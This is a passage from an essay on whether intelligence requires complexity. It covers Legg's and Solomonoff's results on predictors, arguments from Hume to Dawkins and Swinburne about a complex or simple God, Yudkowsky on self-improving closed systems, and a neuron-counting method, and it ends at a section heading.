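Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. They also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no world model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*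 (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose their actions partly at random.

The recovery procedure in this result is one fixed program, so combining it with a short program for the agent would give a short program for the model. The agent's Kolmogorov complexity therefore cannot be much lower than that of the simplest sufficiently accurate model of its environment. The complexity of that model is tiny for a board game with short rules but would be large for a city.

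The theorem also gives limited support to the increment claim. Mastering goals four times as deep halves the permitted error, so each probability takes about one more bit to describe. This increase disappears when the probabilities follow a simple rule, as they do for a fair die.

But the information the agent must hold is stored knowledge about one particular environment. A program that can learn to act in many environments need not contain models of them before it starts. The theorem also shows only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. We need theorems about learning to find out how complex the ability to learn has to be.

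### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The best-known ideal of learning has a very short definition. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published it in 1964 as a way to predict the next symbol of any sequence. *Solomonoff induction* considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far. Each program p gets the weight 2^−|p|, so every extra bit of length halves its weight. Leaving out some technical details, the probability that the next symbol after x is a 1 is

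P(1 | x) = (total weight of programs whose output begins with x1) / (total weight of programs whose output begins with x)

For example, after 01010101, a program that repeats "01" forever predicts a 0. A program that prints those eight digits and then only ones predicts a 1, but it is longer and so gets less weight.

Solomonoff induction quickly learns to make the best possible predictions for any sequence that a program can generate, including sequences with a random element. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, extended it to an agent called *AIXI*. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and fits its experience so far, and it weights these programs as Solomonoff induction does. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best actions later.

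Solomonoff induction and AIXI have short definitions, but no computer can run them, so they do not refute the floor claim. Running them would require knowing which programs will eventually produce another symbol and which will run forever without producing one, and no general procedure can decide this (the halting problem).

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, then a student of Hutter's and later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no method computers can run is both nearly as short and nearly as powerful, at least by one standard of power.

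Legg considered infinite sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate, and measured their complexity by K, the Kolmogorov complexity. A predictor is a program that reads the start of a sequence, always finishes, and outputs a guess at the next symbol. Legg gave predictors unlimited time, storage and data. A predictor p *learns to predict* the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some number m such that

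p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m

In words, the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes. The number m can be enormous, and nobody has to know what it is.

For any one sequence there is a predictor about as simple as the sequence, since it can run the shortest program for the sequence and read off the next symbol. But no predictor learns every sequence. Take a predictor that first guesses 0 and afterwards repeats the last symbol it has seen. It gets every symbol of 101010… wrong:

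| Symbols seen | Guess | Actual next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The same trick works against any predictor p. Write a program that runs p on the symbols produced so far, outputs the opposite of p's guess, and repeats. Because p always finishes, this program never gets stuck, and p is wrong about every symbol of its output. The program consists of p plus a fixed piece of code, of length c, for running p and reversing the guess. The sequence that defeats p, which we can call ω, therefore satisfies

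K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Using random numbers does not help the predictor, because the program can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

The main theorem follows in two steps. Suppose that p learns to predict every sequence with a complexity of n or less. Since p never learns ω, the complexity of ω must be greater than n. Combining this with the inequality above gives

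n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, so K(p) > n − c

A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself.

Legg also showed that a predictor need not be much more complex than that. The predictor has n built in, along with h, the number of programs of length n or less that produce symbols forever. After k symbols, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 symbols. It then picks one of these whose first k symbols match the sequence so far and predicts that program's next symbol. Once k is large enough, only programs that produce symbols forever get that far, and any that generate a different sequence already differ from the data, so every prediction is correct.

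Nearly all of this predictor's length comes from the number h, which is needed to determine when to stop waiting for programs that will never produce another symbol. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of length n or less, so an encoding of h takes at most about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits. The simplest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 therefore has a complexity between about 1,000 and 1,021 bits, give or take a constant at each end.

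If we measure a predictor's intelligence L by the largest n for which it learns every sequence of complexity n or less, the increment claim is nearly true, because the minimum complexity m(L) rises by about one bit for each extra bit of L. The constants and the logarithmic term still leave room for short stretches where m(L) could stay level.

Legg proved that for every n there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence's own complexity is only slightly above n. His proof uses a master predictor that finds all the valid predictors shorter than n bits, counts each one's mistakes so far, and copies the guess of whichever has made the fewest. The hard sequence always does the opposite of what the master predictor guesses, so at every step the predictor being copied makes another mistake. Because there are only finitely many predictors, all their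 counts grow without limit, and none of them ever learns the sequence.

### Powerful predictors that nobody can verify

Legg's last theorem limits what can be proved about powerful predictors. For every n, there are programs that learn to predict all sequences of complexity up to n. But for any consistent formal system that can express the claim that a particular program does this, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove the claim for any program.

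The argument resembles Chaitin's proof that high values of K are unprovable. Suppose a program searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then prints p. The program must contain a description of the formal system, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If it found a proof, p would have a complexity of at most about log₂ n plus a constant. But the main theorem requires p to have a complexity of at least about n. These bounds contradict each other for large n, so no such proof exists.

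Legg estimated that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concluded that beyond some point the development of very general predictors has to become experimental. Someone could still write and run such a predictor, but they could not prove how powerful it was.

### Complex sequences that simple predictors can learn

Legg's main theorem is about learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity, so it doesn't imply that a predictor must be as complex as each sequence it learns. For example, a random string of a million bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a program that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the first million symbols. That program is useless on other kinds of sequence, but a more general predictor can also be short. It can search for the shortest repeating pattern that fits the data and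 predict that the pattern will continue. If the sequence is a block of a million random bits repeated forever, this program makes no mistakes once the block has appeared twice. It doesn't need to contain the million bits, because it can read them from the data.

Legg proved a much more general result of this kind. One fixed, short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate using fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce the nth symbol, for all but finitely many n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the symbols seen so far and continues for at least one more. It then ranks these programs in a fixed order, shortest first, and predicts the next symbol from the first program's output. If no program qualifies, it predicts 1.

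Let q be the first program in that order that generates the sequence fast enough. Once n is large enough, q is always among the programs the predictor keeps. Only finitely many programs come before q. Each one either disagrees with the data at some point, stops producing output, or generates the right sequence, in which case copying it causes no mistakes. So the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

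This covers practically every sequence that anyone could generate, including the digits of pi and the prime numbers. If a sequence is not covered, every program that generates it must exceed the time limit again and again. If a program exceeds the limit at the hundredth symbol, for example, it takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps to produce the first hundred symbols. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Legg notes that the result would still hold with a much faster-growing limit than 2ⁿ, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

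The main theorem still applies to this short predictor, so it fails to predict some sequence of about the same low complexity. But generating that sequence requires running the predictor at every step and reversing its guess, and the predictor is far too slow for this to finish within the time limit. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore ones nobody could compute in practice. For sequences within the time limit, m(L) stops rising at the length of this short program, so the increment claim fails.

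### Trading length for time

Nobody could use Legg's short predictor, though. After n symbols it has to run about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs for up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, or about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps in total. At a billion billion steps a second, its running time grows as follows:

| Symbols seen | Steps for one guess, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 4.4 millionths of a second |
| 40 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 56 days |
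| 60 | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | 170 billion years |

A longer program can be much faster. Suppose a good pseudorandom generator turns a secret 128-bit seed into an endless sequence. A predictor with the seed built in is 128 bits longer than one without it, and it predicts every symbol immediately. A predictor without the seed can try all the seeds in turn, which takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. If no shortcut exists, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, those 128 bits save ten trillion years on a computer that tests a billion billion seeds a second.

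In 1973 the Soviet-born computer scientist Leonid Levin showed that this trade is possible for any problem whose answers are easy to check. His *universal search* runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length. It takes at most about 2^|p| times as long as the fastest program p that solves the problem, where |p| is the length of p in bits. One short program can thus replace every specialised program for such problems, but it may have to run 10³⁰ times as long as a specialised program of only 100 bits.

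Real animals and machines have to act in seconds, so they may need complexity for speed even where a short program would eventually succeed. Legg points out that his main argument also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a single guess takes almost no time. On such a measure, a more powerful predictor has to be longer, slower or both. But the argument does not determine how much longer it must be. None of these theorems rules out a fairly short program that quickly learns a wide range of realistic patterns.

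The extra length may also be stored knowledge. The 128-bit seed helps with only one sequence, just as a table of opening moves helps a chess program only at the start of a game. A program that stores many such shortcuts would be faster at familiar problems but no better at learning new ones.

Legg acknowledged this difficulty. He wrote that the problem becomes trivial if one limits the time needed to generate the sequences but not the time available to the predictor. He suggested that researchers restrict both and also take into account how quickly a predictor learns, though he expected the mathematics to be much harder.

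### Does better AI have to be more complicated?

A short program that continues a repeating pattern can predict sequences far more complex than itself. People in online discussions of AI have wrongly cited Legg's theorem as proof that a program can predict complex sequences only if it is equally complex. They concluded from this that AI systems will inevitably become more complicated and harder to understand as they improve.

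The second part depends on a link between better AI and Legg's scale of power, and that link is missing for present systems. Many language models have a fixed limit on how much text they can take into account at once. If such a model's parameters don't change and it always makes the same prediction from the same text, it can learn, in Legg's sense, only sequences that eventually repeat. Only a finite number of different stretches of text fit within the limit, and if the model's predictions are all correct from some point on, the same stretch must always lead to the same continuation. The model therefore cannot learn the non-repeating sequence 101001000100001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, even though a program of a few dozen characters can generate it.

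By Legg's standard, even a huge language model of this kind has very little power. Engineers could make it far better at mathematics or conversation without raising its score by much. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can hold 16 billion bits, while Legg's theorem requires only enough complexity to match the small range of sequences that the model can learn completely. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the next improvement to need more complexity.

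Better AI may still be more complicated for other reasons. A system that answers questions about the world has to store facts about it, and a system that must answer quickly may need to store shortcuts. Kolmogorov complexity also differs from difficulty of understanding. A long list of telephone numbers can have high complexity and be easy to understand, and a very short program can behave in ways its author can't foresee.

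### Dependence on the reference machine

The choice of universal computer also limits Legg's theorem. Changing the computer alters every K by at most a constant, so the theorem holds on every computer. But a predictor's power, like its complexity, depends on the computer, because power here means learning all sequences whose K on that computer is at most n.

Legg's predictor for n = 1,000 has a complexity of about 1,000 bits on an ordinary machine. An engineer could build it into a second universal machine, as in the earlier example of the chess program, so that its complexity there is only one bit. The main theorem implies that its power there is also low, at most a constant, because the sequence it fails to predict is now simple too. The program makes exactly the same guesses on both machines, but it counts as complex and powerful only on the first.

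For agents that act, the effect is more drastic. Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments, with simple environments counting most. If V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here K is in the exponent, so a constant of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 10³⁰.

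In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, however unintelligent, there is a universal machine on which its score is as close as one likes to the maximum. The version of AIXI that is ideal for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. In one example, the chosen machine makes AIXI act as if departing from a fixed routine would probably end all future reward. As long as the routine brings some reward, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never learns that departing would be harmless. Hutter, who had invented AIXI, thus conceded that its optimality depends on the choice of machine.

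In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett applies a similar criticism to complexity in general. He argues that simplicity is a property of a program's form, whereas the ability to generalise is a property of what the program does. How the two relate depends on what interprets the program, such as a computer's hardware. With a suitable interpreter, any behaviour can have a simple form. He thinks simple programs tend to generalise well in practice because processes such as natural selection favour interpreters that give versatile behaviours simple forms.

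His argument shows that we can't judge a program's ability from its length alone. But if most of a system's design is in a specially built interpreter, the system is not simple, even if its program is short. We can avoid this trick by describing the whole system, including the interpreter, for an ordinary machine. That still leaves an uncertainty of a few thousand bits, which is too large to tell whether a small gain in intelligence requires a small gain in complexity.

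## The claim in arguments about God and self-improving machines, 1779 to 2025

People argued about whether a capable mind must be complex long before anyone could measure complexity in bits. In the eighteenth century the argument was about God. Many thinkers held that the order in nature, such as the fit between an animal's organs and their uses, showed that a mind had planned it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume examined this reasoning in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a conversation between Cleanthes, who defends it; Demea, who thinks God is beyond human understanding; and Philo, a sceptic.

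In Part IV, Philo says that a God who planned the world as an architect plans a house would need many distinct ideas, arranged in a plan as orderly as the world. If order needs explaining, "a mental world, or universe of ideas, requires a cause" as much as a world of objects does. He sees no evidence from experience that ideas fall into order more readily than matter, since thoughts become disordered in madness just as bodies do in decay. If ideas could arrange themselves without a cause, matter might do so too. Philo would therefore rather stop at the material world than go one step beyond it.

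Cleanthes answers that we can know the cause of something without knowing the cause of that cause. Philo accepts this only when the cause is more general than its effects. Naturalists make progress when they explain many particular events by one general law, even if they can't explain the law itself. But an ordered mind, Philo argues, would be one more particular thing, no easier to explain than the ordered world.

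### Dawkins's argument from improbability

The British evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins turned Philo's point into an argument about probability in *The God Delusion* (2006). He named it after a remark attributed to the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who is said to have compared the chance origin of life to a hurricane assembling a Boeing 747 in a scrapyard. Dawkins replied that God would be at least as improbable as the aeroplane. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg (2009), in *Dawkins’s Gambit, Hume’s Aroma, and God’s Simplicity*, reconstructs the argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

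1. If God exists, he designed the complex things in nature, and nothing outside God explains him.
2. Anything that designs complex things is at least as complex as they are.
3. So God, if he exists, is at least as complex as the things in nature, and nothing outside him explains him.
4. It is very improbable that anything so complex exists without an outside explanation.
5. So it is very improbable that God exists.

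In an earlier book, *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins had also concluded that a designer explains nothing, because the designer's own origin remains unexplained.

Step 2 is stronger than the floor claim that an intelligent designer can't be simple. It requires the designer to be at least as complex as whatever it designs. Wielenberg complains that Dawkins repeats this step many times but hardly argues for it.

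Whether step 2 is true depends on the measure. For structural complexity it is doubtful, because a programmer can write a few lines that fill a huge grid with more interacting cells than the programmer has neurons. For Kolmogorov complexity (K), we can prove something close to it. Suppose a designer follows fixed rules and produces an object x. A program that runs the designer and picks out x is then a program for x, so

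K(x) ≤ K(designer) + (bits needed to pick out x) + c

where c is a small constant. A designer of one very complex object must therefore be complex itself, unless much of the detail comes from chance or from its surroundings. But if x is the whole universe, K(x) may be small. On Yudkowsky's guess that the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, the inequality requires a creator of only about 500 bits, give or take the constant. So on this measure step 2 is nearly true, but it doesn't make God very complex.

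### Can something without parts be complex?

Several philosophers objected that Dawkins had the wrong kind of God in mind. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (2009), in *Thomas Nagel on Explanations*, argues that a watch or an eye suggests a designer because it consists of many precisely arranged physical elements. It would be an incredible fluke if purposeless laws alone had brought them together. Nagel points out that God, as believers conceive of him, is not a physical object and so has no elements whose arrangement needs explaining.

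In *The Dawkins Confusion*, the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that God is not complex by Dawkins's own definition. *The Blind Watchmaker* calls something complex if it has parts whose arrangement is unlikely to have arisen by chance alone, but Plantinga says God is a spirit and so has no parts.

This doesn't fully answer Philo, who treated ideas as the parts of a mind. Dawkins, too, wrote that even a God without neurons would have to be more elaborate than the largest brain or computer. A mind that remembers the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no questions holds a million bits, whether or not it is physical, because information content doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. But Dawkins's argument also needs step 4, where Nagel's objection is stronger. A large amount of information is improbable if it had to come together by chance, and believers don't think God came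 together at all.

Plantinga similarly argues that a case against God can't start from the assumption that everything consists of particles, because that assumption already rules out God. If everything does consist of particles, a being that knew a great deal would be improbable, because so many particles would have to be arranged in the right way.

Plantinga also argues that traditional believers think God exists necessarily, meaning that he could not have failed to exist. A necessary being has a probability of 1. We can still be unsure whether there is a necessary being with God's attributes, just as someone who hasn't checked can reasonably be unsure whether a large number is prime, even though the answer is a necessary truth. Plantinga replies that Dawkins would need an argument against such a being, and that Dawkins doesn't give one.

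Plantinga responds to the charge that a designer explains nothing with a thought experiment. Explorers on a distant planet find machines that look and work like tractors, and their leader concludes that intelligent beings built them. Plantinga thinks it would be silly to object that the builders must be at least as complex as the tractors, because the builders explain the tractors even if nobody can yet explain the builders. This is a good answer to the claim that a complex cause never explains anything. But we would expect the builders to have a history, perhaps an evolutionary one, whereas theists treat God as the point where explanation ends. Plantinga accepts this and says that every explanation ends somewhere, including a materialist's, which ends with elementary particles.

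### A simple God

Many traditional theologians reject step 2. According to the doctrine of *divine simplicity*, God has no parts, physical or mental. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas reasoned that anything with parts needs a cause to unite them, so a God without a cause can't have parts. On this view, God's knowledge, power and existence are the same thing.

In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Demea says that God's mind never changes and contains no distinct thoughts. Cleanthes replies that a mind without distinct and successive thoughts has no reason, will or love, and "is no mind at all". Wielenberg quotes a modern defender of Demea's view, who answers that better knowers know in simpler ways, and that we can no more imagine God's knowledge than a dog can imagine thinking of a million oak trees at once. The comparison shows that minds can exist which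 we don't understand, but not that any of them lack parts, since the human thinking that a dog can't imagine depends on a brain with billions of parts.

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne defends a different kind of simplicity. He thinks God is the simplest kind of person there could be, because God's power, knowledge and freedom have no limits. A limit would need an explanation of why it lies at one point and not another, whereas zero and infinity need none. In *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, Swinburne (2011) adds that simplicity largely determines how probable a hypothesis is before any evidence is considered, but only for hypotheses that are meant to explain something.

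In the newspaper review *Dawkins On Swinburne*, Dawkins (1996) found this absurd because such a God would have to attend to every human being's actions, feelings and prayers at once. After the two men debated in June 2023, Dawkins wrote in *Whatever “Divine Simplicity” means to Theologians* that Swinburne uses "simplicity" in the scientific sense, and that this makes his argument nonsense.

Dawkins judges God's complexity by what God would have to do, while Swinburne judges it by the number of properties in a description of God. A short description can specify an enormous amount of activity, as "list every prime number" does, so Dawkins's objection doesn't prove that the description of God is long. But Swinburne's description is short partly because it relies on the reader to supply much of the meaning of words like "person" and "knowledge".

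Around 2025 this dispute reappeared on Substack. The blogger Matthew Adelstein described God as a mind without limits and considered such a mind simpler than one with particular limits. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*, that taking away a limit means adding an ability. If removing limits made things simpler, he argued, a starship would be simpler than a biplane because it has fewer limits.

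Adelstein's better examples were that an infinite universe is simpler to describe than one exactly 10 quintillion metres across, and that "knows every fact" is shorter than "knows every fact but one". In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten accepts that removing an exception can simplify a theory, but denies that this works for minds. The phrase "mind without limits" is short, but no computer can run it. An unlimited mind must be able to add numbers, for instance, and every known way of doing so takes some code.

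A defender of Adelstein can reply that description length depends on the reference machine, and that "mind" might be a single built-in command on some machine, like the chess program built into a computer. Alexander answers that if the universe had such a command, brains would presumably use it instead of building up thought neuron by neuron. He also suggests that the penalty for assuming a mind is the size of a file that can run it, such as the file of adjustable numbers in a trained AI system. That estimate could be far too high, because a file's size is only an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity. For example, AlphaZero's trained network has a much shorter description than the list of its numbers.

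### Wielenberg's assessment

Wielenberg concludes that Dawkins's argument fails because it works, at best, only against a God that few believers have in mind. He thinks Hume's *Dialogues* contain a better case, with a separate objection to each of three conceptions of God.

| Conception of God | Does Dawkins's argument apply? | Wielenberg's conclusion, based on Hume |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and complex, and might not have existed | Perhaps | Improbable |
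| Immaterial and complex, and exists necessarily | No | Unnecessary |
| Immaterial and simple, and exists necessarily | No | Obscure at best, incoherent at worst |

The second objection comes from Part IX of the *Dialogues*, where Cleanthes asks why the material universe could not be the thing that exists necessarily. If a complex God can exist without an outside explanation, perhaps a complex universe can too, and then we would not need God to explain it. We can imagine the universe not existing, but that does not distinguish it from God, whom we can also imagine not existing.

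Wielenberg objects to the idea of a simple God because believers want God to make the universe intelligible. The less we understand what kind of mind God has, the less his existence explains. A believer could accept this and still believe in God for other reasons, so the objection weakens God's role as an explanation more than it counts against his existence.

Wielenberg also considers a compromise, in which God's mind is simple but his ideas are complex. He argues that a God who knows all the real numbers must have either one infinitely complex idea or infinitely many ideas, so the complexity remains. This is right if complexity is measured by the number of items. But a mathematician can define the whole set of real numbers in a few lines, while most individual real numbers have no finite description. If complexity is measured by description length, knowing all of them may require less complexity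 than knowing a single one.

### The encyclopaedia and the library

Participants in a 2009 online discussion looked for a better argument that God must be complex. One wanted to answer Christians who say that God is simple, like a perfect circle, and proposed that if God knows at least what is in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, he must be complex enough to store it.

One reply was that a library of all possible books contains the encyclopaedia, yet is far simpler than the encyclopaedia alone. Suppose the encyclopaedia has 250 million characters of eight bits each, or 2 billion bits. The library holds every possible sequence of 2 billion bits, which makes 2^2,000,000,000 books. A very short program can print them all by counting up from zero in binary.

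| | Bits stored | Length of a description |
|---|---|---|
| The encyclopaedia | 2 billion | about 670 million bits with ordinary file compression |
| The whole library | 2 billion × 2^2,000,000,000 | a few hundred bits |
| The encyclopaedia, as a numbered book in the library | 2 billion | a few hundred bits, plus up to 2 billion for the number |

The catch, shown in the last row, is that a book's shelf number is as long as the book. A library of three-bit books has eight volumes, from 000 to 111. If we number them from zero, the book 101 is number five, which is 101 in binary, so its shelf number is the same as its text. The same is true in the large library, where the encyclopaedia's number is 2 billion bits long.

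A cleverer catalogue could give shorter numbers to books that compress well, but there is a limit:

K(book) ≤ K(library) + (bits needed to point to the book) + c

If the encyclopaedia's true K were 500 million bits, even the best catalogue would need nearly 500 million bits to identify it. The library is simple only because nobody has chosen anything from it. Nobody could use the whole library to answer a question, because it also contains every false encyclopaedia.

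Another participant objected that God can presumably tell useful books from nonsense, and that this ability is complex. The person who had proposed the library replied that they had never meant God was simple, only that his knowledge might compress into a short program that generates it. The program might be longer than ten lines, but it wouldn't have to contain the encyclopaedia if it could develop and learn. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration is similarly short, yet it separates possible paths of moving objects from impossible ones.

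How well this works depends on the kind of knowledge. A short program can generate the theorems in an encyclopaedia by working through proofs. To work out the name of a river, it would have to simulate a whole universe and know where in it to look.

A third participant pointed out that knowledge learned from outside doesn't make a mind less probable to begin with. If we judge a hypothesis by the length of its description, we should describe the mind as it starts out, not everything it later reads. A person who memorises an encyclopaedia doesn't become a less likely kind of creature. This is a reply to the claim that a mind which knows a lot must have started out complex. It applies less well to a creator who knew the facts before there was a world to look at, because such a creator would have to work them out or have them from the start.

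A mind that knows everything might even have a shorter description than one that knows only the encyclopaedia. If a short program generates the whole universe, as Yudkowsky supposes, most of the description is needed to locate the facts about one planet. Someone asking a question from that planet can supply the location, though. If the universe involves real chance, the outcomes have no short description, and a mind that knows them all must either store them or observe them.

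### If intelligence has a simple key

A common argument against gods compares two programs. One simulates Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, and the other simulates Thor, the Norse god of thunder. The first is far easier to write, so physics is a much simpler explanation of lightning.

One commenter argued that if intelligence has a simple mathematical basis, so that a short program can produce a powerful mind, then a rule that favours short programs, such as Solomonoff's, doesn't count strongly against an intelligent creator. Such a mind might even be simpler than current physics, with its long list of elementary particles. The commenter didn't conclude that there is a god, because the evidence suggests that the universe runs on physics, but argued that description length alone may not settle the question.

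Another participant guessed that the shortest programs for a god are longer than the shortest programs for physics, but not enormously longer. Under Solomonoff's rule, each extra bit halves a program's weight. A creator whose program is 20 bits longer than the one for physics therefore starts out about a million times less probable, and one whose program is 100 bits longer starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. But the choice of reference machine can change either length by thousands of bits, so the rule gives no dependable answer if the two lengths are close.

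Adding up the probabilities of many possible gods doesn't obviously help the case for a god. Each god may be improbable without the total being low, but there are also many possible sets of natural laws, and their probabilities add up in the same way.

The main answer to the awkward consequence is that Thor has particular motives as well as intelligence. He gets angry and takes sides. Nobody expects a short formula for intelligence to produce those motives too, so a program for Thor would need many more bits to specify them. The same applies to a God who loves people and answers prayers. On this view, specifying God's love takes more bits than specifying his mind, though nobody in the discussion calculated how many more.

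A creator's motives must also lead to this particular world. If a program runs a creator who then chooses the laws of physics, it is also a program that produces those laws, so

K(laws) ≤ K(creator, including motives) + c

A creator therefore can't be simpler than the laws by more than a constant. At best, describing the creator could be the shortest way to specify the laws, which would make the creator a real simplification.

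One participant worked out how that might happen. A short program simulates a simple universe until a superintelligent being appears in it. The program then describes to this being every possible world up to some size and asks which one best satisfies the wishes of its inhabitants. If the answer is our world, the program has predicted our laws of physics without containing them. The participant thought this was possible in principle but didn't believe it. Even if our world were the best by some god's standards, the simulated being's standards might differ slightly, and that could change the prediction. The being might also refuse to answer questions, and our world doesn't look like the best one by any simple standard. Someone else observed that if the world were the best by some moral rule, the rule alone would be a shorter explanation than a god who follows it.

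### Can a closed system become smarter?

If a designer had to be at least as complex as what it designs, a computer program could never write a program more complex than itself. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky replied to people who had drawn a similar conclusion about self-improving machines. He quickly dismissed the idea that whatever builds an intelligent thing must be equally intelligent, because that would make Einstein's mother a great physicist.

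A more careful version of the argument uses Kolmogorov complexity:

1. A closed system, which takes in nothing from outside and has no source of true randomness, cannot raise its Kolmogorov complexity.
2. A system that solves all problems up to size N must have a complexity of about N.
3. So a closed system can never widen the range of problems it solves, and a machine can become smarter only by taking in data from the world.

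The first premise is right apart from a small correction. Anyone who has the starting state and the number of steps t can run the system to get the later state. The later state's complexity can therefore exceed the starting state's by only about log₂ t bits, which is about 40 bits after a trillion steps.

The second premise is about the halting problem, the problem of telling which programs eventually stop. As in Legg's proof about predictors, one can build a program, only slightly longer than the solver, that uses the solver to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. So no solver can work for all programs much longer than itself.

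The conclusion still doesn't follow. Solving all problems up to size N may require a complexity of N, but adding complexity doesn't by itself add ability. The theorem limits what a system of a given complexity can do, and a system can be far below that limit. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states solved the halting problem even for all machines with up to 50. A system that far below its limit can improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

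AlphaZero did something like this, though only for board games, when it taught itself to play with hardly any change in its Kolmogorov complexity.

The right extra bits would help in principle. A solver could use an exact count of the programs of length N or less that eventually stop to determine when to give up on the rest, much as Legg's predictor uses its built-in number. But a machine that came across this count would have no general way to check that it was correct.

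Yudkowsky therefore doubts that opening the system would solve the problem. He imagines a light in the sky that flashes the right answers. An observer could rely on the light only if it happened to trust it from the start, and in a universe that a computer could simulate, no light could give the right answer for every program. Reading someone else's proof wouldn't get a system past the limit either. With unlimited memory, a closed system could write out every possible experience up to a certain length, along with its own reaction to each, and so find the same proof by itself.

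His most extreme example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, invents science and spreads through countless galaxies. The civilisation's complexity stays at about 400 bits. One person on Earth is far more complex by this measure, because specifying a particular brain takes a lot of information, but the civilisation would be much better at mathematics. Its ability would come from natural selection, which keeps what works, and from minds that learn from what has worked before. Neither needs anything from outside the simulation.

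Finding out which part of the universe one is in requires outside information, such as a view of the stars, and can't be done by reasoning alone. A closed machine could improve at mathematics and still be ignorant of chemistry on Earth or of what its users want. The argument about closed systems is correct for this kind of stored knowledge, but it mistakenly equates that knowledge with intelligence.

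Yudkowsky does accept one limit on a closed mind's mathematics. The *Busy Beaver* number for n is the largest number of steps that any machine with n internal states takes before stopping. He expects that a self-improving mind without senses could not find this number for n = 100, because finding it would settle the halting problem for all machines of that size. He sees no reason to think that a mind with senses would do better. A real machine would probably reach a practical limit much sooner, because it lacks the memory and time to simulate a universe.

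## Counting neurons across species, 2005 to 2026

Yudkowsky's imagined civilisation gets better at mathematics while its complexity hardly changes. To find out whether intelligence and complexity can vary independently in real brains, biologists need a measure that works on animals. Brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. For a long time, biologists had to estimate that number by cutting a brain into thin slices, counting the neurons in small samples under a microscope and scaling up the result. This was slow, and badly chosen samples could give a wrong total because neurons are much denser in some places than in others.

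In 2005 the Brazilian neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster method, the *isotropic fractionator*, which gets rid of the uneven density by turning the brain into a liquid. The researcher cuts the brain into its main parts and grinds each one in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei gives the number of cells. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, and a dye that sticks to DNA makes them glow under a microscope. An antibody then marks the nuclei that contain NeuN, a protein found in nearly all neurons but not in other brain cells.

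If a drop of volume v contains n nuclei, the whole liquid has volume V, and a fraction f of the nuclei contain NeuN, then

neurons = (n / v) × V × f

For example, 120 nuclei in a drop of 100 nanolitres means 1.2 million per millilitre. If the liquid fills 500 millilitres, it contains 600 million nuclei, and if 40% of them have NeuN, 240 million came from neurons.

*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that the method gives results comparable to careful counts on slices. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that repeated samples of the same liquid typically vary by 10% or less. But grinding destroys every connection. The method gives only one of the three counts that make up structural complexity, the number of parts (N), for each brain region.

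### Equal weights, unequal numbers

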